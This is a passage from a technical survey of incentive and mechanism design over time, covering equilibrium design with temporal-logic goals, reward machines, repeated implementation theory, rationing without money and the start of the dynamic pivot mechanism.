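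The finite list also removes the problem with margins, since the next value down is a definite amount lower. If payments in the bottled-water game must be whole numbers, the lowest-cost change turns the 1 into −1, at a cost of exactly 2. For one-shot games, Han and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the exact optimum. In random tests with six actions per player, its results matched those of a slower integer program every time. For zero-sum Markov games they offer only the integer program, and the problem with margins returns because continuation values are averages over possible next states, so the values of two actions can differ by much less than the smallest step between rewards.

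## Taxes and subsidies for goals that stretch over time

In the work on zero-sum games, the designer specifies a policy for every player in every state. Many designers instead have a goal that many different policies would meet. For example, someone who runs a warehouse wants every order delivered and no robots colliding, but doesn't care which robot takes which aisle. Whether such a goal is met depends on the whole course of play.

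In *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019) asked how a designer can use rewards to get self-interested players to meet a goal that stretches over time. They call this equilibrium design because the designer changes an existing game instead of writing a new one. Their concurrent games are Markov games without chance, so the players' joint action determines the next state. In *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to cover the players' welfare.

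### Writing the goal down

The designer states its goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing infinite runs of play. Each state carries labels such as "collision" or "request". The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". Three typical goals are:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$: the robots never collide.
- $\mathbf{G}(\text{request}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}\,\text{served})$: every request is eventually served.
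- $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,\text{delivered}$: deliveries happen again and again, without end.

Gutierrez and colleagues also consider a smaller language, GR(1), whose formulas all have the form

$$(\mathbf{GF}\psi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathbf{GF}\psi_m)\rightarrow(\mathbf{GF}\varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathbf{GF}\varphi_n).$$

This means that if certain things keep happening, certain others must keep happening too. For example, if parcels keep arriving, deliveries must keep taking place. The second goal in the list also fits if the states record whether a request is waiting, because it then means "again and again, no request is waiting". The first doesn't fit, because a single early collision doesn't affect what happens again and again.

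### Long-run averages and punishment

The players care about their long-run average reward, or mean payoff:

$$\mathrm{mp}(r)=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}r_j.$$

Changing the payoffs in finitely many periods doesn't change this average, so the one-step deviation test no longer works. In the fishery, a crew that grabs once and then returns to restraint still averages 2, so there is no gain under the test. But a crew that grabs at every opening while the other restrains gets 5 every other period, an average of 2.5.

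Gutierrez and colleagues use punishment to test whether a run is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Each strategy is a finite-state machine that can react to past play, so the players can punish anyone who departs from the agreed run. A player's punishment value in a state is the highest average payoff it can get from there when all the others try to minimize that payoff. The run is an equilibrium outcome exactly when no player can depart from it at any point and reach a state where its punishment value exceeds its average payoff on the run.

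A crew in the fishery has a punishment value of 1, because against constant grabbing it can get only 2 every other period. Mutual restraint gives each crew 2, so it is a Nash equilibrium without any payments. Mutual grabbing is also a Nash equilibrium.

Like any Nash equilibria, these can depend on threats that players would have no incentive to carry out. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2026) studies subgame-perfect equilibria, which rule out such threats. He proves that deciding whether a mean-payoff game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges is NP-complete. Some mean-payoff games have none, so a designer who requires credible threats may have no equilibrium to choose.

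### Two robots and two routes

In an example from Gutierrez and colleagues, two delivery robots share a grid three squares wide and two high. Robot A shuttles between opposite corners (0,0) and (2,1), and robot B between (2,0) and (0,1). At each step, each robot must move one square in any direction, including diagonally. Every move costs 1, and each arrival at the next corner earns 3.

The shortest trip takes two moves and passes through one of the middle squares, (1,0) or (1,1). A robot earns −1 on the first move and 3 − 1 = 2 on the second, so it averages ½ per move by either route. The robots never meet if A uses (1,0) and B uses (1,1), but they collide on every trip if both always pass through (1,1) at the same time. Both patterns are equilibria because no robot can average more than ½.

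The designer can offer A an extra 1 for each arrival through (1,0), and B an extra 1 for each arrival through (1,1). A trip by the assigned route now earns −1 + 3 = 2 over two moves, an average of 1, while the other route still averages ½. Each robot can guarantee itself an average of 1 whatever the other does, so it must get at least that in every equilibrium. Because the strategies are finite-state machines, play eventually repeats in a loop, and a robot that left its assigned route anywhere in the loop would average less than 1. Both robots therefore end up permanently on their assigned routes. The two routes share no square, so timing doesn't matter.

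Paying only A would not be enough, because B would still earn ½ on either route and might choose the one A is using.

A reward scheme $\kappa$ adds a non-negative whole number $\kappa_i(s)$ to player $i$'s reward whenever play is in state $s$. This added reward depends only on the state, so the designer can reward an action only if the next state shows that the player took it. The scheme's cost is the sum of its entries, $\sum_i\sum_s\kappa_i(s)$, and must not exceed a budget $\beta$.

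Like the one-time cost in the zero-sum work, this cost does not reflect how often each payment is made. If each robot's moves are listed separately, the scheme above has four entries of 1 and costs 4, but the designer pays an average of 1 per step forever. The cost also depends on how finely the model divides states. Splitting a state in two to record more detail doubles the cost of the payments in that state.

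### One good equilibrium or only good ones

Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish two problems. In weak implementation, the designer wants a scheme within budget under which at least one Nash equilibrium satisfies the goal. In strong implementation, the new game must have at least one equilibrium, and all its equilibria must satisfy the goal. The game may still have many equilibria, whereas the zero-sum work required a unique one.

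If the robots' designer wants collisions to stop eventually, the weak problem requires no payments because a collision-free equilibrium already exists, but the strong problem does require them.

To solve the weak problem, the algorithm guesses a reward scheme and strategies for punishing each player. It then computes each player's punishment value and deletes every move that some player could profit by deviating from. Finally, it searches the remaining graph for a run that satisfies the goal and gives each player at least its punishment value. For the strong problem, it must also verify that every equilibrium run satisfies the goal.

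The results for these problems and their variants are as follows:

| Question | LTL goal, weak or strong | GR(1) goal, weak | GR(1) goal, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scheme within the budget? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient budget? | FPSPACE-complete | FP$^{NP}$-complete | FP$^{\Sigma_2^P}$-complete |
| Is a given number the smallest budget? | PSPACE-complete | D$^P$-complete | D$_2^P$-complete |
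| Is the cheapest scheme unique? | PSPACE-complete | $\Delta_2^P$-complete | $\Delta_3^P$-complete |

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The weak problem with a GR(1) goal is in NP. The proof consists mainly of a reward scheme and the punishments that support one good equilibrium. A computer can check it by solving linear programs whose variables count how often a repeating loop uses each edge of the graph.

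The strong problem is to decide whether there is a scheme such that every equilibrium is good, so finding one good equilibrium doesn't prove that a scheme works. $\Sigma_2^P$ is the class of problems with this "there is … such that for every …" form. Gutierrez and colleagues prove the problem hard by encoding logical formulas of the same form in a game, where the designer's payments set some of the variables and an opposing player sets the others.

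With LTL goals, both problems are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. Deciding whether a graph contains a run that satisfies an LTL formula is already PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is also enough to go through all the schemes and check their equilibria, so the stronger requirement doesn't move the problem into a higher class.

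Finding the smallest budget is as hard as the travelling salesman problem, even with a single player. In the proof, the player can retire at any time to a state with a good steady income, and the designer wants the player to keep visiting every city. The designer must compensate the player for what it loses on each leg of the tour, so the smallest budget equals the cost of the cheapest tour.

The number of possible schemes also grows quickly. With $m$ player-state pairs and a budget of $\beta$, there are $\binom{\beta+m}{m}$ schemes. For two players, five states and a budget of 10, this is 184,756, and increasing the number of states to ten raises it to about 30 million.

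### Adding the players' welfare

A scheme can meet the designer's goal and still leave some players badly off. The 2024 version therefore lets the designer set a minimum for utilitarian welfare (the sum of the players' average payoffs) or egalitarian welfare (the payoff of the worst-off player).

Suppose robot B is less efficient and spends 2 units of energy per move. Without subsidies, it averages −½ in equilibrium, so it would eventually run out of energy. A designer who requires an egalitarian welfare of at least 0 rules this out. The subsidy of 1 per arrival is just enough, because B then earns −2 + 2 = 0 per trip.

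Gutierrez and colleagues report that adding a welfare minimum doesn't change the complexity of either the weak or the strong problem. However, they define the requirement in terms of the worst equilibrium, while their proofs only require a good equilibrium that meets the minimum. For strong implementation, this is easy to fix by also counting an equilibrium as bad if its welfare is too low. For weak implementation with a GR(1) goal, the NP result holds if only the good equilibrium has to meet the minimum. If every equilibrium must meet it, the problem gains a condition on all equilibria, which is what makes strong implementation harder.

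### Taxing players who have goals of their own

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) studies taxes on players who each have their own LTL goal and consider their average costs only when choosing between runs that do equally well on that goal. No tax, however high, can make such a player give up its goal. In one example, two robots want above all never to crash into each other, and the designer uses taxes to get them to pick apples and deliver them to a basket.

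A static tax depends only on the current state and joint action, while a dynamic tax can also depend on the history. For weak implementation, dynamic taxes can do no more than static ones. If a static tax makes all costs equal, the players care only about their goals, and every equilibrium that any tax scheme could produce is still an equilibrium. The designer then only has to check whether one of these equilibria satisfies the designer's objective. Deciding this is 2EXPTIME-complete, a far harder class than PSPACE, because the players' goals are now temporal formulas.

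For strong implementation, Hyland and colleagues prove that dynamic taxes are strictly more powerful than static ones. To remove a bad equilibrium, the designer must give some player a reason to deviate from it. Static taxes can't always do this, because they charge the same amount for an action whatever came before it. The strong implementation problem is at least as hard as 2EXPTIME, and they conjecture that it is harder still, but its exact complexity is open.

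### Payments with a memory

Subsidies can also depend on history, which is useful for goals containing "never". Under the fixed scheme, the two delivery robots eventually stop colliding, but they may collide a hundred times first, because early collisions don't change either robot's average payoff. Larger fixed payments wouldn't prevent this, for the same reason.

Suppose instead that the designer pays a robot the extra 1 per arrival only as long as it has never entered a square on the other's route. A robot can then average 1 by staying off those squares, whatever the other does, but once it enters one it can average at most ½ from then on. So in every equilibrium both robots always stay on their own squares and never collide.

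A payment scheme of this kind is called a reward machine. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) brought the idea into equilibrium design from reinforcement learning. A reward machine has finitely many internal states and moves between them as the game proceeds, and the payment at each step depends on both the machine's state and the game's. The robots' machine has to record only whether each robot has ever strayed. A fixed reward scheme is a reward machine with a single internal state.

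Najib and Perelli also change the designer's goal. Their designer is a principal that pays the players out of its own long-run average payoff, and the budget limits how much it can pay in any one step.

In their example, a robot carries goods from $t$ to $m$ through one of two corridors, $l$ or $r$. It can also turn back from a corridor to $t$, and from $m$ it returns directly to $t$. The robot earns nothing anywhere, so every run is an equilibrium. The principal gets 2 when the robot is at $m$, 1 when it is at $l$ and 0 elsewhere. The principal can pay at most 1 per step. In the worst equilibrium for the principal, the robot moves back and forth between $t$ and $r$, and the principal gets nothing.

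A machine that pays 1 when the robot reaches $m$ from $l$ makes the loop $t, l, m$ the robot's best choice. The principal then averages (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3. Under a fixed scheme, the payment can't depend on which corridor the robot came through. If the principal pays 1 at $m$, the robot is indifferent between $l$ and $r$, and the principal may average only 1/3. Paying 1 at both $l$ and $m$ makes the robot choose $l$, but with the extra payment the principal again averages 1/3, and no other fixed scheme does better.

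The principal can do better by paying only after every second delivery, which raises its payoff to (3 + 3 − 1)/6 = 5/6. If it pays after every $k$-th delivery, it gets $1-1/(3k)$. A larger $k$ requires a larger machine but always gives a slightly higher payoff, so no machine is optimal. This works because the robot responds to any difference in its long-run average, however small.

Memory helps so much in this example partly because payments must be whole numbers. If the principal could pay 0.1 at $l$ and 0.1 at $m$, the loop $t, l, m$ would again be the robot's best choice, and the principal would average 2.8/3, or about 0.93, without memory. The "never collide" example doesn't depend on the size of the payments.

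Najib and Perelli's main question, the payoff improvement problem, is whether some machine within the budget can raise the principal's payoff by more than a given $\Delta$. The weak version compares the best equilibria before and after the change, and the strong version compares the worst. Because an optimal machine may not exist, they work with values accurate to within a chosen $\varepsilon$. They report that both versions are in $\Delta_2^P$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. They prove that the strong version is NP-hard and the weak version is coNP-hard.

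Their method treats the machine as an extra player whose moves are payments. For the weak version, the algorithm correctly searches for the combination of payments and equilibrium play that is best for the principal. For the strong version, it searches for the worst combination, so it picks the worst machine as well as the worst equilibrium. In the corridor example, its search would include a machine that pays the robot to use $r$, and its result would wrongly imply that no machine can raise the worst payoff by more than ½. The strong version requires the machine whose worst equilibrium is best for the principal, so the upper bound for that version still needs a proof.

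The proof that the strong version is hard also shows that a strong guarantee can mean little in practice. The principal stops a bad outcome from being an equilibrium outcome by paying one player if two players' choices match and the other if they differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently, so no equilibrium in deterministic strategies leads to the bad outcome. Hyland and colleagues' taxes can remove bad equilibria in the same way. But players who reach that situation still have to choose something, and the principal then gets the outcome it wanted to exclude.

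### Chance, hidden information and tests

All of these designers know the whole game, including what each player wants, and nothing in the game happens by chance. Relaxing either assumption can make the problem much harder. The 2019 paper notes that mean-payoff games in which players can't see everything are generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Brice notes that no algorithm can always tell whether a stochastic game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs in given ranges when players may randomise and care about expected payoffs. He proves that the problem becomes NP-complete if all the players are extremely averse to risk.

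Random transitions are easier to handle with a single player. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Savas, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that plans over a limited period in a Markov decision process. Under certain assumptions, its algorithm finds the cheapest sequence of incentives in polynomial time. The principal can get the behaviour it wants without revealing its goal if the transitions are deterministic, but may have to tell the agent the goal if they are random.

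The complexity results describe the worst case, and there is little evidence about ordinary cases. Gutierrez and colleagues, Hyland and colleagues, and Najib and Perelli report no experiments, although Gutierrez and colleagues suggest extending EVE, an existing tool for analysing equilibria.

The nearest tests come from machine learning. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) generates reward machines automatically from a description of a team's task. In the paper's benchmarks, these machines match or outperform earlier ones, but the agents share a task, so the designer doesn't have to overcome conflicting interests.

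*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies agents with different temporal goals in eight stochastic games whose transition probabilities the agents don't know. After training, estimates are made of how often each agent meets its goal and how much any agent could gain by deviating. The paper doesn't change rewards to steer the agents, but a designer could use the same estimates to test a proposed subsidy in a game too large or uncertain to solve exactly.

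## Repeated implementation: future decisions in place of payments

The fishery's designer needed a fine of 1.2 because the crews responded only to the current state. Crews that remember the past can sustain restraint without a designer. Suppose both crews restrain until one grabs, and then both grab at every opportunity. The crew that grabs first gets 5 today, and two periods later mutual grabbing begins, which is worth about 10.5 to it at that point. After discounting, the total is about 13.5, against 20 for restraint. The threat is credible because mutual grabbing is an equilibrium, so neither crew gains by abandoning the punishment alone. Restraint is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

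This trigger strategy works in the fishery at any discount factor above about 0.72. The folk theorem generalizes this result. If players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs they can jointly produce can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

That includes many bad outcomes too. For example, the crews might take turns, with one grabbing and the other restraining at each opening. The crew that grabs first gets about 14.5 and the other about 11.8. Both get more than the 10.5 they would get after either broke the pattern, so turn-taking is also an equilibrium, although it produces about 26 in total instead of 40. Weak implementation is therefore trivial here, but strong implementation, which requires every equilibrium to be good, is harder than in a one-shot game because repetition adds so many equilibria.

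### What a designer needs when play happens once

Implementation theory is the part of mechanism design that studies strong implementation. The designer writes the rules without knowing the players' current preferences, which are determined by a state of the world $\theta$ that the players see and the designer does not. A social choice function $f$ gives the outcome the designer wants in each state. The mechanism maps the players' messages to an outcome.

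The main danger is a joint lie. In state $\theta'$ the players might all behave as they would in $\theta$, and so get $f(\theta)$. To break up the lie, the designer needs a player who would gain by objecting in $\theta'$ but would not have gained by making the same objection in $\theta$. Eric Maskin's monotonicity condition requires such a player to exist. Whenever $f(\theta)\neq f(\theta')$, there must be a player $i$ and an outcome $b$ with

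$$u_i(f(\theta),\theta)\ \ge\ u_i(b,\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i(f(\theta),\theta')\ <\ u_i(b,\theta').$$

Maskin proved that a mechanism can implement $f$ in Nash equilibrium only if $f$ satisfies this condition. With three or more players, the condition is also sufficient if $f$ gives nobody a veto, meaning that it picks any outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first.

*Efficient Repeated Implementation* (Lee and Sabourian, 2011) and *Repeated Nash implementation* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2017) extend the theory to players who interact repeatedly. Mezzetti and Renou give an example in which monotonicity fails. A seller's good has a value of either 10 or 14 to a buyer. Both know the value, and the designer wants them to trade at a price equal to it. Suppose the value is 14 and both report 10. The seller would like to object, but it cares only about money, so any objection that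 pays it more than 10 would also tempt it when the value really was 10. The buyer likes trading at 10 even more when the value is 14 than when it is 10. Neither player's preferences reverse in the way monotonicity requires, so no one-shot mechanism works.

### Efficiency takes over

In Lee and Sabourian's model, the players live forever and nature draws a new state each period from the same distribution, regardless of what happened before. This is a special case of a Markov game in which the players' actions never affect the next state, so it does not cover the fishery. The designer plans which mechanism to use in each period, and the choice may depend on the mechanisms and messages of all earlier periods. Lee and Sabourian call this plan a regime.

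Simply repeating a good one-shot mechanism can fail. Lee and Sabourian give an example with three players, two states and three outcomes:

| | Payoff from *a* | Payoff from *b* | Payoff from *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, state 1** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 1, state 2** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 2, state 1** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 2, state 2** | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **Player 3, state 1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
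| **Player 3, state 2** | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The designer wants *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2. Maskin's mechanism achieves this in a single period. If the players face it every period, however, they can always claim that the state is 2 and get *b* for ever. Player 1 would prefer *a*, but a lone objection has no effect if the objector would also prefer the requested outcome in the claimed state. Player 2 is getting its favourite outcome. Player 3 could gain 1 in state 1 by switching the outcome to *c*, but the others would respond by returning to honest play, which produces the outcomes the designer wants. If the states are equally likely, player 3 averages 3.5 under the lie and 3 under honesty, so this threat deters it at any discount factor of at least 2/3.

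Some goals cannot be achieved under any regime. In another of Mezzetti and Renou's examples, a principal hires two experts who know which of two tasks is worth doing. The useful task costs each expert 1 if both work on it, the useless one costs nothing, and the principal wants to pay a wage of 1 for useful work. Honest experts net 0, but if both name the wrong task, each nets 1. In a one-shot setting, the principal can turn this into a prisoner's dilemma in which honesty is the selfish choice. An expert who tells the truth while the other lies nets 2, and the liar nets −1. But when the game is repeated, the experts can sustain the lie with a trigger strategy, as the fishing crews can.

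Lee and Sabourian prove that this holds generally. Players who lie about the state can change which of $f$'s outcomes they get. If some mixture of the average payoffs from such lies is strictly better for every player than $f$, then sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium that achieves it under any regime. In this equilibrium, they behave as they would in other states, and if anyone deviates, they all return to honest play, which gives every player less. So with patient players, the designer can implement only goals that leave no such joint gain.

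### A floor under every player's future

The more surprising half of the result is that efficiency is also nearly enough. Lee and Sabourian's regime asks each player, in every period, to announce a state and a whole number. If all players but at most one agree on the state, the designer carries out $f$ for that state. The numbers have no effect on today's outcome and only decide what happens next:

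- If everybody announces zero, the same mechanism runs again.
- If exactly one player announces a positive number, that player gets a fixed schedule from the next period on. In some periods it chooses the outcome as a dictator, and in the others the designer imposes an outcome that is poor for it. The designer sets the mix so that the schedule is worth exactly what $f$ is worth to that player.
- If several players announce positive numbers, the one with the highest becomes dictator for ever.

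In any equilibrium, every player expects at least its value under $f$ from the second period on, because otherwise it could have announced a positive number one period earlier, without losing anything, and received that value. No player announces a positive number in equilibrium. If one did, at least one other player would get less than a dictator gets and could do better by announcing a higher number. The first mechanism is therefore used in every period. Since $f$ is efficient, no player can get more than its value under $f$ without another getting less, so every player gets exactly that value.

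In the three-player example, the lie that produced *b* forever gave player 1 a payoff of 0, while $f$ gives it an average of 2. Player 1 would average 3.5 as dictator, so a schedule that makes it dictator for four-sevenths of the discounted time is also worth 2. Player 1 claims this schedule, which ends the lie. The mechanism uses no payments, and no player becomes dictator in equilibrium.

The abstract describes the result as holding "with minor qualifications", which are worth spelling out. For three or more players, they are as follows:

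- No mixture of payoffs from rules using the same outcomes as $f$ may make one player better off and none worse off. This guarantees the right payoffs. To guarantee the right outcomes too, no other rule using those outcomes may give everybody the same payoffs.
- For each player there must be some fixed outcome that is on average no better for it than $f$, with a small extra condition for ties. In at least one state, two players must also disagree about the best outcome.
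- The discount factor must be above 1/2. Below that, today counts for more than the whole future, and a schedule of good and bad periods can't hit every value in between. If the designer can use money to fine-tune the values, any discount factor will do.
- The guarantee starts in the second period. All the players might lie in the first, because there was no earlier period in which to object.

With two players, the designer can't tell who is lying when their reports differ. For each pair of conflicting reports, it therefore needs an outcome that would not reward either player for having lied.

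Asking people for ever-higher numbers is also an odd rule for an institution to use. *Complexity and repeated implementation* (Lee and Sabourian, 2015) replaces this device with simple, finite mechanisms. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomisation then gives the right outcome at every history, again with minor qualifications. Equilibria with randomisation may remain, but they are worse for all the players.

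### Objecting before the lie happens

Maskin monotonicity governs implementation in a single period, and efficiency governs it over an endless future with patient players. Mezzetti and Renou connect the two with a condition called dynamic monotonicity. It requires that, for every plan in which the players misreport states over time and get a wrong outcome at some point, some player has an objection at some date. Here, an objection consists of an outcome today together with a continuation value. The player must strictly gain by objecting if the others are following the plan, and must not gain if everybody is honest.

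A player can object to a lie before it is told. Suppose the buyer and seller meet twice, with quality drawn anew each time. The seller expects a second-period price of 12 if they will both be honest then, and 10 if they plan to report low quality whatever happens. The designer therefore lets the seller object in the first period and fix the second-period price at 11. A seller who expects honesty declines, and one who expects the lie accepts. A separate objection, available to the buyer, handles lies in the first period. The second meeting thus lets the designer achieve a goal that was impossible with only one.

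Dynamic monotonicity is necessary for repeated implementation with any number of periods and any discount factor. It is also sufficient when there are three or more players and nobody has a veto, and this result covers the first period, unlike Lee and Sabourian's. The condition is the same as Maskin's when there is one period and easier to meet with any larger finite number. With infinitely many periods and patient enough players, it implies Lee and Sabourian's requirement that the players have no strict joint gain from lying.

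For the two experts, the condition gives an exact threshold for the discount factor $\delta$. Suppose both claim that task A is useful. The principal can offer either one a reward for disputing the claim, on condition that the objector works on A alone afterward. The objector then loses nothing if the claim is false and 3 if it is true, so the reward can be worth up to 3 without tempting an honest expert to dispute a true claim. The lie is worth 1 in every period, or $1/(1-\delta)$ in all. The reward can exceed that only if $\delta$ is below 2/3, so less patient experts are easier to keep honest. If the relationship has a known last period, the principal can keep even patient experts honest.

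The condition is hard to check in general, because there are infinitely many ways to lie over an infinite future. For the infinite case, Azacis and Vida (2019), in *Repeated Implementation*, break it into two easier tests. The first is that somebody must have a reason to object whenever the players lie about a single period and are honest afterwards. The second is that a related repeated game must have a unique efficient equilibrium payoff, equal to the value of $f$. A computer can check the second test approximately. They also show that dynamic monotonicity is sufficient without the veto condition when there are at least three players and mechanisms may randomise.

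An efficient $f$ can therefore be implemented from the first period exactly when it passes the single-period test, so a weaker form of monotonicity is still required alongside efficiency. Rules that maximise the sum of the players' payoffs pass this test in a standard economic setting, even though they can fail Maskin's. Azacis and Vida attribute this to promises about the future, which serve the same purpose as side payments in a one-shot mechanism.

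### Rationing when only one player knows

All of this relies on players who know each other's preferences and can expose one another's lies. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) studies a case where only one player knows the relevant fact, so nobody else can expose a lie. In each round, a principal can supply a good at cost $c$ to an agent who values it at either $h$ or $l$, with $l<c<h$. Only the agent knows the good's current value, and the agent always wants the good. The principal counts both the agent's benefit and the cost, so it wants to supply the good only when the value is high. A hospital has this problem with patients who like a nurse's attention whether or not they urgently need it.

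The value follows a two-state Markov chain in which a high value today makes a high value tomorrow more likely. The principal could charge $c$ if payments were allowed, but without them it can only make a claim today reduce the agent's later payoff.

Guo and Hörner show that the principal can do better than the natural scheme of giving the agent a fixed number of tokens to spend when it likes. They start with a two-round example in which $h=3$, $l=1$ and $c=2.25$. The first value is equally likely to be high or low, and it stays the same in the second round with probability $\kappa$. An agent with one token spends it in the first round if its value is high and saves it if its value is low. By saving, the low-value agent gives up a unit worth 1 for one worth $3-2\kappa>1$ on average, which is more than it needs to be willing to wait. The principal can instead supply the second-round unit with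 probability $1/(3-2\kappa)$, which leaves the agent just willing to wait.

At $\kappa=0.7$, the principal gains 0.05 from the token and about 0.17 from the better scheme. Above $\kappa=0.75$, the principal loses from using the token, while the better scheme remains worthwhile up to about $\kappa=0.86$.

The optimal rule for an endless relationship is an entitlement, a number of units the agent may claim in a row without justification. The entitlement drops by one each round, whether or not the agent claims the unit. If the agent forgoes the unit, the principal adds just enough units to the end of the entitlement to make a low-value agent indifferent between claiming and forgoing. Adding units at the end requires fewer of them, because the agent's value will have had time to recover by then.

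The bookkeeping is simplest when values are independent from round to round. Let $U$ be the average utility the principal has promised the agent, $q$ the probability of a high value and $\mu$ the mean value. The promise for the next round is

$$U_{\text{claim}}=\frac{U-(1-\delta)\mu}{\delta},\qquad U_{\text{forgo}}=\frac{U-(1-\delta)\,q(h-l)}{\delta}.$$

Forgoing the unit raises the next promise by $(1-\delta)l/\delta$. Discounted to today, this increase equals $(1-\delta)l$, the value of the unit to a low-value agent.

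### Why the good years end

As long as the promise stays away from its limits, the agent claims the good when its value is high and forgoes it when its value is low, so every decision is efficient. But the principal can promise no less than zero and no more than one unit per round, and with probability 1 the promise eventually reaches one of these limits. A long enough run of claims takes it to zero, after which the agent never gets the good again, while a long enough run of forgone units takes it to the maximum, after which the agent gets the good in every round, even when its value is low.

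When values are independent, the odds have a simple formula:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{never again})}{\Pr(\text{always})}=\frac{(c-l)/l}{(h-c)/h}.$$

For instance, with $h=0.6$, $l=0.4$ and $c=0.5$, the relationship ends in "never" 60% of the time and in "always" 40% of the time. If the value is high in 60% of rounds, the efficient phase is worth 0.06 per round to the principal. Afterwards the principal gets 0 per round under "never" or 0.02 under "always". The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so being more patient doesn't change the odds.

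The optimal rule ends badly because some waste is unavoidable and late is the best time for it. The agent doesn't yet know its distant values, so distant promises can reward restraint without interfering with today's decision. A patient principal also gives distant waste less weight than immediate waste. An earlier version, *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015), compares the rule's average loss with that of token schemes when values are independent. If $1-\delta$ falls by a factor of 100, the loss falls by a factor of about 100 under the optimal rule but only about 10 under tokens.

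Persistent values make it harder to reward the agent with future units. An agent whose value is low today expects it to stay low for a while, so units in the near future are poor compensation. The principal has to promise more of them, and the promise reaches one of its limits sooner. In a numerical example where the first-best payoff is 0.5, the principal gets about 0.24 if values stay the same 90% of the time, and about 0.40 if they are nearly independent. If values never change, future units cannot work as a reward, and the principal can only supply always or never. The earlier version proves that persistence hurts the principal in a continuous-time version of the model. The agent may gain or lose from persistence.

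The problem is that values stay the same from round to round, not that they are predictable. If values alternated perfectly between high and low, the principal could offer the agent a choice between all the odd rounds and all the even ones. The agent would choose the rounds in which its value was high, without any loss of efficiency.

Institutions use point systems of this general kind. *Dynamic assignment without money* (2025) mentions the National Kidney Registry, an American exchange platform that rewards hospitals with points for their contributions, and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, which uses points to assign students to dormitories throughout their studies. But simple versions can be inefficient. Guo and Hörner cite calculations by Hauser and Hopenhayn showing that when two players trade favours, a rule that gives every favour the same weight loses up to 30% of the surplus.

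### Patience, commitment and shared knowledge

Patience can sustain both good and bad behavior. It lets the crews keep the fishery open and lets the experts keep lying, so a designer can't say whether it helps without knowing what the players would do with it. An endless horizon can also sustain either kind of behavior. If the crews know which season is the last, both will grab in it, and reasoning backwards, they will grab at every opening before it. A known ending therefore destroys good cooperation as well as collusion.

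Commitment is the more doubtful assumption. Lee and Sabourian's designer must be willing to give one player permanent control because of a single message. They point out that the fallback outcomes can often be efficient, in which case the players would have no shared reason to renegotiate. Under Guo and Hörner's rule, however, both sides would prefer to abandon the agreement and start again once the promise reaches zero, and an agent who expects this has less reason to limit its claims now. Guo and Hörner suggest that a rule that survives renegotiation would keep the promise above some minimum, so the agent would never lose the good permanently. This removes one of the two bad outcomes but also weakens the punishment for overclaiming.

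Lee and Sabourian also assume that every player knows all the others' preferences in each period. This is plausible for a buyer and seller inspecting the same good, but much less so for voters or bidders. For players with private and independent preferences, they point to work by Jackson and Sonnenschein, whose mechanism limits how often a player may report each preference. If the players are patient enough and the horizon is long enough, all its equilibria give payoffs close to the efficient ones. This approximate guarantee covers payoffs computed at the outset, not the outcome at every point of play.

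## The dynamic pivot mechanism: when preferences are private and change

Guo and Hörner's principal had to ration its good because it could not charge for it. A designer who can charge a single agent can simply set the price at the cost of supply and let the agent decide. When several players want the same good, the right price for one depends on what the good is worth to the others, which only they know. Their values may also change, sometimes because of the designer's decisions. For example, a firm given a radio licence for a year learns what the licence is worth to it.

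In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) show how to charge players whose preferences are private and change over time. Each player has a private state, which is what it currently knows about its own payoffs. The next state depends only on the present one, the designer's decision and chance. In each period the players report their states, then the designer makes a decision and collects payments. The designer knows the payoff functions and transition probabilities but can't see the states, and it wants to make the decisions that maximise social welfare over time. One player's state gives no information about another's, and each player's payoff depends only on the decision, its own state and what it pays.

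### Charging players for the losses they cause

The one-shot version of this problem has a well-known solution, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each player reports what every possible decision is worth to it, and the designer picks the decision $a^*$ with the highest total. Each player then pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give the payment as

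$$p_i=\max_b S_{-i}(b)-S_{-i}(a^*),$$

where $S_{-i}(b)$ is what decision $b$ is worth to everybody except player $i$, found by adding up the value $v_j(b)$ for every other player $j$. The first term is the most the others could get if player $i$ were absent, and the second is what they actually get.

After paying, player $i$ is left with its marginal contribution, which is the total value of $a^*$ to everybody minus the most the others could get without player $i$. The player can't influence the subtracted term, so it does best when the designer maximises the true total, and an honest report makes the designer do that. The second-price auction is a special case, in which the winner deprives the runner-up of the item and pays the runner-up's bid.

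Now suppose two jobs share one machine for two periods, and the machine can do one job per period:

| | Value if served first | Value if served second |
|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 10 | 5 |
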